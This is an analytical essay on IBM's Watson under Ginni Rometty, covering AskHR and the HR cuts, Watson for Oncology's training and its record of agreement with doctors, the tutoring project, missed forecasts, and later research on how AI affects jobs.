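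The app fits the design claim, since users decide whether to go for the run. It augments the user's intelligence, but to the trainer it is a cheaper competitor. It might not have taken much work from trainers, because few of the 160 million can have been paying $80 an hour, and some people who start exercising with an app may hire a trainer later. Still, Plank was promoting the app as a way to save the trainer's wage, and Rometty had just invited him to talk about "Cognitive Coaching".

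Kenichi Yoshida of SoftBank then brought out Pepper, a humanoid robot that used Watson to talk to customers. He said it was "working as the customer service staff" in 10 branches of Mizuho Bank, with 100 planned, and selling coffee machines for Nestlé in more than 100 shops, with 1,000 planned. At the bank, Pepper described financial products and led likely buyers to the human staff at the counter, so it may have brought those staff more business. In the shops, it asked people what coffee they liked and recommended a machine itself, and Yoshida reported that sales had gone up. Neither he nor Rometty said whether a person had done this job before, so the demonstration is not evidence that anyone lost one. But IBM was promoting a machine as a member of staff only three months after Rometty's assurances to the Gartner audience.

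The medical company Medtronic had a product on the same stage that fitted her phrase better. Its app would warn people with diabetes of dangerously low blood sugar up to three hours ahead, which no doctor or nurse had been doing.

### AI in IBM's own offices

A longer test began under Rometty in 2017, when IBM's human resources department introduced AskHR, a chatbot that answered employees' questions about benefits. "Nobody used it," Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's human resources chief, told Fortune (2024). So in 2018 IBM told its 21,000 front-line managers that HR staff would no longer help with their inquiries, which meant they could not choose a person's help over the chatbot's. By IBM's own account, the chatbot's satisfaction score was −35 in its early days and later rose to +74.

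In April 2019 Rometty told a CNBC conference that IBM had cut its HR department by 30 percent as it made wider use of AI, and that the remaining jobs paid more and involved higher-value work. According to CNBC's report, reposted by gotcha!, she also named human resources as a profession in which AI was replacing people because it could do much of the work better. One of the new tools, built with Watson, predicted which employees were about to quit. Rometty said it was roughly 95 percent accurate and had saved $300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*. The better jobs were what she had promised in 2017, but her forecast was broad enough to fit the smaller department too.

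Her successor, Arvind Krishna, was blunter. In May 2023 he said that IBM would slow or suspend hiring for back-office roles, which employed about 26,000 people, and that he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30 percent of them over five years. Ford (2023), in *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*, put this at roughly 7,800 jobs, some of which IBM would cut by not replacing people who left. Krishna expected machines to take over tasks such as writing employment verification letters, but he did not expect them to evaluate workforce productivity for at least a decade. IBM then said that it had no "blanket hiring 'pause'", according to CRN's *IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*. The 7,800 jobs would be 30 percent of these back-office jobs but 3 percent of IBM's workforce at the time, which Rometty could fairly have called a very small percentage.

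Two years later, Krishna confirmed that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees, and AskHR was automating 94 percent of routine HR tasks. IBM's total employment had nevertheless risen because it used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople, according to *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025). SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, noted that IBM did not say when it had made the cuts. The rise in total employment is evidence against the fear that AI must shrink a company, but it doesn't show that the HR staff who were replaced got any of the new jobs.

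IBM also began laying off thousands of workers in November 2025, days after Krishna had promised to hire more graduates, Fore (2025) reported in *IBM’s CEO admits Gen Z’s hiring nightmare is real*. Three months later, LaMoreaux announced that IBM would triple its entry-level hiring. She said the jobs had to be redesigned because, of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, "AI can do most of them", according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Junior programmers would now do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, and HR staff would step in on chatbot conversations instead of answering every question themselves, Fortune (2026) reported. These changes fit Rometty's prediction that every job would change.

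By 2026 IBM's executives openly discussed employment as a choice for management. Its finance chief, Jim Kavanaugh, said the company had gained $4.5 billion in productivity over three years, and that firms had to decide whether to take such gains as profit or reinvest them in growth and people (Knight, 2026, *Workforce economics reshapes AI strategy*). Krishna said IBM's customers needed help with several goals, including doing the same work or more with fewer people (Millward, 2026, *IBM CEO Krishna*).

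### Evidence from beyond IBM

Economists have since tested Rometty's call-centre example, though with newer technology than Watson. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could change or ignore. Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell a little. This is strong support for the claim about tasks, for this kind of work. But the study did not measure how many agents the company went on to hire.

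In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers. They found that after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate tasks, rather than to help with them. This partly vindicates Rometty, because it suggests that the difference between augmenting and replacing workers matters for jobs. But employers can use the same model for either, so a supplier's intentions don't determine which happens. The study is also observational, and although it allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, other changes in the demand for young workers could explain some of the fall.

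An article by IBM cites the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that nationally, fears of AI displacing today's workers remained "largely speculative". Both findings can be true, because young people in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a fall in their employment would barely change the totals. The change is easier to see in some industries, such as Indian IT. India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer graduates by October 2026, and experts warned of a future shortage of experienced staff, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples with developing future* (2026).

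### Whether the name was meant to calm fears

At Davos in 2017, after Rometty described Watson's work on cancer, Zakaria asked her what humans would do if a computer could do all that. She said it would augment their work, and explained why she disliked the term "AI". "AI said replacement of people, it carries some baggage with it," she said, as quoted in O'Reilly's *The True Meaning of AI*. Zillman took this as an effort to soften a bold claim. IBM also had a commercial reason to be reassuring. Hospitals could not get much out of Watson without their doctors' cooperation, and Rometty told Zakaria that some doctors had resisted at first.

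Rometty's defence is that "augmented intelligence" described a real design aim. Watson did rank its answers and estimate its confidence in them years before she adopted the phrase. But IBM's engineers had built those features to win a quiz show, in which Watson pressed the buzzer without human approval. The features let IBM sell Watson as an adviser, but IBM still had to decide to limit it to that role.

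IBM adopted the aim as formal policy in January 2017, when Rometty presented three "principles for the Cognitive Era" to employees and then to the Davos audience. The first, purpose, stated that IBM's AI existed "to augment human intelligence" and should remain under human control. IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* defended this partly by arguing that cognitive systems would not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency. The second principle, transparency, committed IBM to disclosing when it was using AI, where the main data and expertise came from and how it had trained the system. It also affirmed that clients owned their business models and intellectual property. The third, skills, committed IBM to helping people learn to work with these systems and do the new kinds of jobs that would emerge.

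These principles would have ruled out a medical system that hid its sources or chose treatments by itself. But they contain no promise about the number of jobs, so AskHR did not break them, even though IBM made it compulsory for managers a year later and cut the HR department. IBM's current version is stronger, giving the purpose of AI as "to augment, not replace, human intelligence". That is still a promise about intelligence, and IBM could keep it while employing fewer people.

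## How her predictions turned out

Rometty seldom gave dates for what the cognitive era would bring, but four of her forecasts had deadlines:

- In January 2016 she told the CES audience that Medtronic's app, which predicted low blood sugar up to three hours ahead, was "going to be out this summer".
- At Tsinghua in October 2016 she predicted that within five years "every important decision will be aided by something like this".
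- Later that month she forecast more than 1 billion Watson users by the end of 2017, according to Taft (2016), in *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Highlights Big Watson AI Bash*, which paraphrases her.
- At Davos in January 2017 she predicted that before December was out, IBM's system would have worked out "what causes 80% of cancers in the world".

### A billion users and three hours' warning

Rometty's forecast of a billion users is hard to check because she did not explain who counted as a user. She said hundreds of millions of people already used systems that contained Watson, most of them run by other companies. At the same conference, Mary Barra, the head of General Motors, showed a car service that used Watson to remind a father to buy diapers before he reached his exit. That driver might count as a Watson user without having heard of Watson. Kuo's account of the Davos interview uses an even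 looser measure, saying that IBM and its partners expected Watson to "touch" a billion people in 2017.

The Medtronic forecast was more specific. At CES the company's chief executive, Omar Ishrak, demonstrated the app with a fictional patient called William, who is about to order a pasta salad in a restaurant. His blood sugar is safe, so he assumes he will be fine. The app combines readings from a glucose monitor with his exercise and recent meals, and warns him that his sugar will be dangerously low in three hours. He eats an apple as well, which prevents the drop.

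Once William has eaten the apple, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. To measure the software's accuracy, Medtronic would have to run it on old readings from patients who had received no warning and count the false alarms and missed episodes. Ishrak gave no such figures in the demonstration, though Rometty called the prediction a "medical breakthrough" at Tsinghua. Medtronic launched the app commercially, as Sugar.IQ, in June 2018, two years after the date Rometty had given.

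### Two versions of the cancer forecast

Discovering what causes a cancer is a much bigger goal than the one IBM's executives described in 2017 for Watson for Oncology, the product that recommended cancer treatments. They said that by the end of the year it would offer guidance on treating 12 cancers that made up 80 percent of the world's cases, according to *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of an investigation by the medical news site STAT. Rometty may have misspoken at Davos, since she had just listed the cancers IBM started with. But her version promised a historic advance in medicine, and STAT found that the system created no new knowledge.

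IBM came much closer to the smaller goal. It had trained Watson on six cancers by June 2017 and planned to add eight more that year, according to a spokeswoman in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* (Darrow, 2017). In July 2018 the company put the total at 13 and said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. These had supported the care of 84,000 patients, almost double the number at the end of 2017, according to IBM figures reported in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). IBM therefore probably reached 12 cancers on time or a few months late, though the value of that depends on what "trained" meant.

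### Reading the patient's record

Cancer is a fair test of Watson because Rometty chose it, telling the Tsinghua students that after *Jeopardy!*, IBM trained Watson on oncology first. Cancer care also tests her claim that Watson could interpret unstructured data, since much of a patient's record is doctors' notes.

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, agreed to help train Watson in 2012. The next year its researchers reported that Watson had correctly identified all the key data in a patient's record less than half the time, according to MIT Technology Review. This is a strict standard, since missing one fact in ten counts as a failure, but a single missing fact, such as a gene mutation, can change the treatment. Doctors' notes were full of jargon, abbreviations and terms that different doctors used differently, so the hospital spent much of its time coding cases by hand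 for Watson to learn from. With data in that form, Watson's recommendations consistently matched the written guidelines. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, pointed out that simpler software could do the same.

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, tried to build its own adviser with Watson and had the same trouble. "Teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," Lynda Chin, who led the project, told STAT. She also wanted Watson to find patterns in how different groups of patients responded to treatment, but no network of hospitals was supplying it with enough records. She said even 10,000 lung cancer patients would not be a very big number. The hospital dropped the project after more than three years. A University of Texas audit found that it had spent $62.1 million and skirted the university system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's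 *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The purchasing was the hospital's failing and has little bearing on Watson. Chin's account of the records is more damaging to IBM, although the company stressed that her project was separate from Watson for Oncology.

### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

STAT's reporters watched three Memorial Sloan Kettering oncologists and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. For each kind of patient, the doctors marked treatments green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). They had to do this even for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although the surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for anything else.

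Watson's advice therefore reflected these doctors' preferences rather than data on which patients had lived longer. Rometty told the Tsinghua students that doctors from five leading institutes had trained Watson on cancer, but this product's recommendations came from about two dozen doctors at one hospital.

Watson also searched the medical literature for studies to show with each recommendation, but it did not base its recommendations on those studies. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had. Rometty had promised Zakaria that Watson would not be a black box because it would show its sources, but the source Kang saw did not explain Watson's recommendation.

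In 2018 STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, then a deputy health chief at IBM, had presented to colleagues the previous summer. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. There were 635 of these cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian, according to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). The hospital replied that it had started with real cases in 2014, but that old records reflect old standards of care, and invented patients can cover a wider range of treatments. Using invented patients is a sensible way to teach a machine what experts currently think, but IBM's John Kelly was still telling an audience in 2018 that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Rometty's own transparency principle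 committed IBM to disclosing how it trained its systems, and the company failed to do this for her favourite example.

The slides also listed unsafe advice. For a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns of fatal haemorrhage. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed this was a test, not a real patient, and STAT found no mention of anyone coming to harm. Any oncologist should catch such a mistake, which supports leaving the decision to a doctor. But UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson nearly 100 percent of the time. Its patients may well have been better off than with a generalist alone, which is probably the best argument for the product, though they also depended most on Watson being right.

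### Agreement with doctors

At Davos, Rometty cited a trial at the University of North Carolina in which Watson and a panel of oncologists considered the same 1,000 cases. She said that they reached the same decision in nearly all of them, and that in 30 percent Watson found something the panel had missed. Most published studies of Watson for Oncology made a similar comparison. Researchers entered patients' details and counted how often the doctors' choice was among Watson's green or orange options.

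Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, reviewed 26 of these studies. Agreement ran from 11.9 percent, for 42 stomach cancer patients in China, to 95.8 percent, for 24 ovarian cancer patients in the same study. Some larger groups give a steadier picture:

| Country | Cancer | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
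|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China | Colorectal | 250 | 81% | 91% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| China | Lung | 310 | 35% | 85% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| South Korea | Colorectal | 656 | 49% | 66% |

The high rates depend heavily on counting the orange options as agreement. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled seven studies with 1,738 patients. Watson rated the doctors' chosen treatment green for 55 percent of the patients and orange for 29 percent. For the rest, Watson either advised against the treatment or did not list it.

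Even a high rate of agreement with doctors would not show that Watson helped anyone. Suppose a hospital's doctors choose the best treatment for 80 of every 100 patients. If Watson always agrees with them, it repeats their 20 mistakes and no patient does better. If it disagrees about ten patients, the agreement rate is 90 percent whether it corrected ten mistakes or made ten new ones.

Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that Watson recommended newer drugs than doctors could prescribe or older drugs than they were using. In China, Watson and the doctors often disagreed about advanced breast cancer because Watson recommended drugs that the country had not yet approved. In South Korea, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer fell from 64 to 20 percent after the public insurer began paying for newer drugs, because doctors switched to them while Watson kept recommending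 the older chemotherapy.

Agreement can also rise because doctors defer to Watson. In an American study of breast cancer decisions, specialists chose a Watson-supported option 81 percent of the time, whether or not they had seen its advice. Among doctors without that expertise, the rate rose from 63 to 88 percent once they saw the advice. That is an improvement if Watson was right, but these figures do not measure whether it was.

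A few researchers looked at survival. In a Chinese study of 235 stomach cancer patients, those whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30 months on average, compared with 16 for the others. But doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is very ill or frail, and such patients die sooner whatever Watson recommends. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for a similar result in colorectal cancer, where patients with advanced disease had worse survival and their treatment matched Watson's advice less often.

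A randomised trial, with Watson's advice available for some patients and not for others, would have dealt with this. Norden told STAT in 2017 that such a trial was unnecessary, comparing Watson to a parachute, which nobody tests in randomised trials. But in slides from that June, he wrote that IBM's agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely", and that a rigorous study would be "very high-risk" and could embarrass the company. A Copenhagen hospital declined to buy Watson after its doctors agreed with Watson's advice in only about 33 percent of cases.

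### The tutor that bored its students

IBM also spent more than $100 million trying to turn Watson into a personal tutor. The project had essentially ended by 2017, according to Toppo (2024) in *A Cautionary AI tale*. Satya Nitta, who led the project's 130 technologists, wanted children to answer in their own words. But many typed "IDK" ("I don't know") or gave shorter and shorter replies, and the tutor had little or no measurable effect on their learning.

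The publisher Pearson, one of IBM's partners, had about 20 people training Watson on thousands of students' answers to textbook questions. Kristen DiCerbo, who worked on this for more than a year, said that Watson could not handle unexpected questions from students. In 2022, at the online school Khan Academy, she tried an early version of the model behind ChatGPT and saw at once that it could hold a conversation that included such questions. Nitta still doubts that any chatbot can keep children interested long enough to teach them.

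### The $10 billion target

Rometty's goal was for Watson to bring in $10 billion a year by October 2023. She had told investors that IBM would eventually disclose Watson's revenue, but her last letter to them gives no figure for it, though it reports cloud revenue to the nearest $100 million. Rometty (2020) instead counts more than 30,000 "client engagements," which could be large contracts or short trials. Even if all 30,000 had been running at once, each would have had to bring in an average of about $333,000 a year to reach the target.

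By the deadline IBM had sold much of the business. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics assets to the investment firm Francisco Partners for an undisclosed price. Five years earlier the division had employed 7,000 people, and IBM had estimated its market at $200 billion. IBM had paid $2.6 billion for Truven, one of the companies it bought to supply the data. In May 2023 IBM revived the name as watsonx, a set of tools that businesses use to build their own AI applications. Any revenue from watsonx could have counted towards the goal for only a few months. IBM almost certainly missed the goal, and by a long way if outside estimates of Watson's early sales were even roughly right.

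### Rometty's defence

In February 2019, Rometty told reporters, "We never overpromised" (Lashinsky, 2019, *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*). She acknowledged that "the world was mesmerized by this idea" and said the whole industry had learned that companies could not just add AI to the way they already worked. When people asked about the size of the Watson business, she said she called it "a capability".

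She has a case on timing, because she had said since 2012 that eras of computing last for decades, and IBM's executives readily admitted in 2017 that Watson for Oncology was in its infancy. But she overpromised when she forecast the causes of most cancers within the year, even if she meant something more modest. Calling Watson a capability is also hard to reconcile with the separate unit and sales target she had given it.

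In 2023, after retiring, Rometty told the Associated Press what she had learned from the early days of AI: "this is a people and trust issue. It is not a technology issue." Some of Watson's history supports this view. At one Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details, and Watson then suggested treatments the doctors already had in mind. Those doctors did not need a second opinion, and better software would not have changed that. But Watson's difficulties with medical notes and students' unexpected questions were technical problems, and later systems handle both far better.

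In the same interview, the interviewer asked Rometty about Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos had collapsed in a fraud case. Rometty said the lesson was that "you don't want to set the expectation so high that you can't make it". She was not talking about Watson, and nobody has shown that IBM committed fraud. But Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, had given the company much the same advice in 2017, when he said it "ought to quit trying to cure cancer".

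### Every important decision

The five-year period in Rometty's forecast ended in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT's public release. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. A weaker claim, that software plays some part in most big decisions, was already close to true when she spoke, since banks used credit scores and drivers followed satellite navigation.

Rometty got the date wrong but was much closer about the direction. By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and many of them ask it about their health, work and money. The system they use is usually not Watson, but her phrase "something like this" allowed for other systems. The strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

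Cancer doctors have begun testing these newer systems too. Wu and colleagues found 15 studies of language models, most small and all using versions that are now well out of date. In one set of ten breast cancer cases, ChatGPT-3.5 matched the doctors only 16 percent of the time. A later study of 171 prostate cancer patients, using ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, found 93 percent agreement. The researchers again measured agreement with doctors, not whether patients lived longer.
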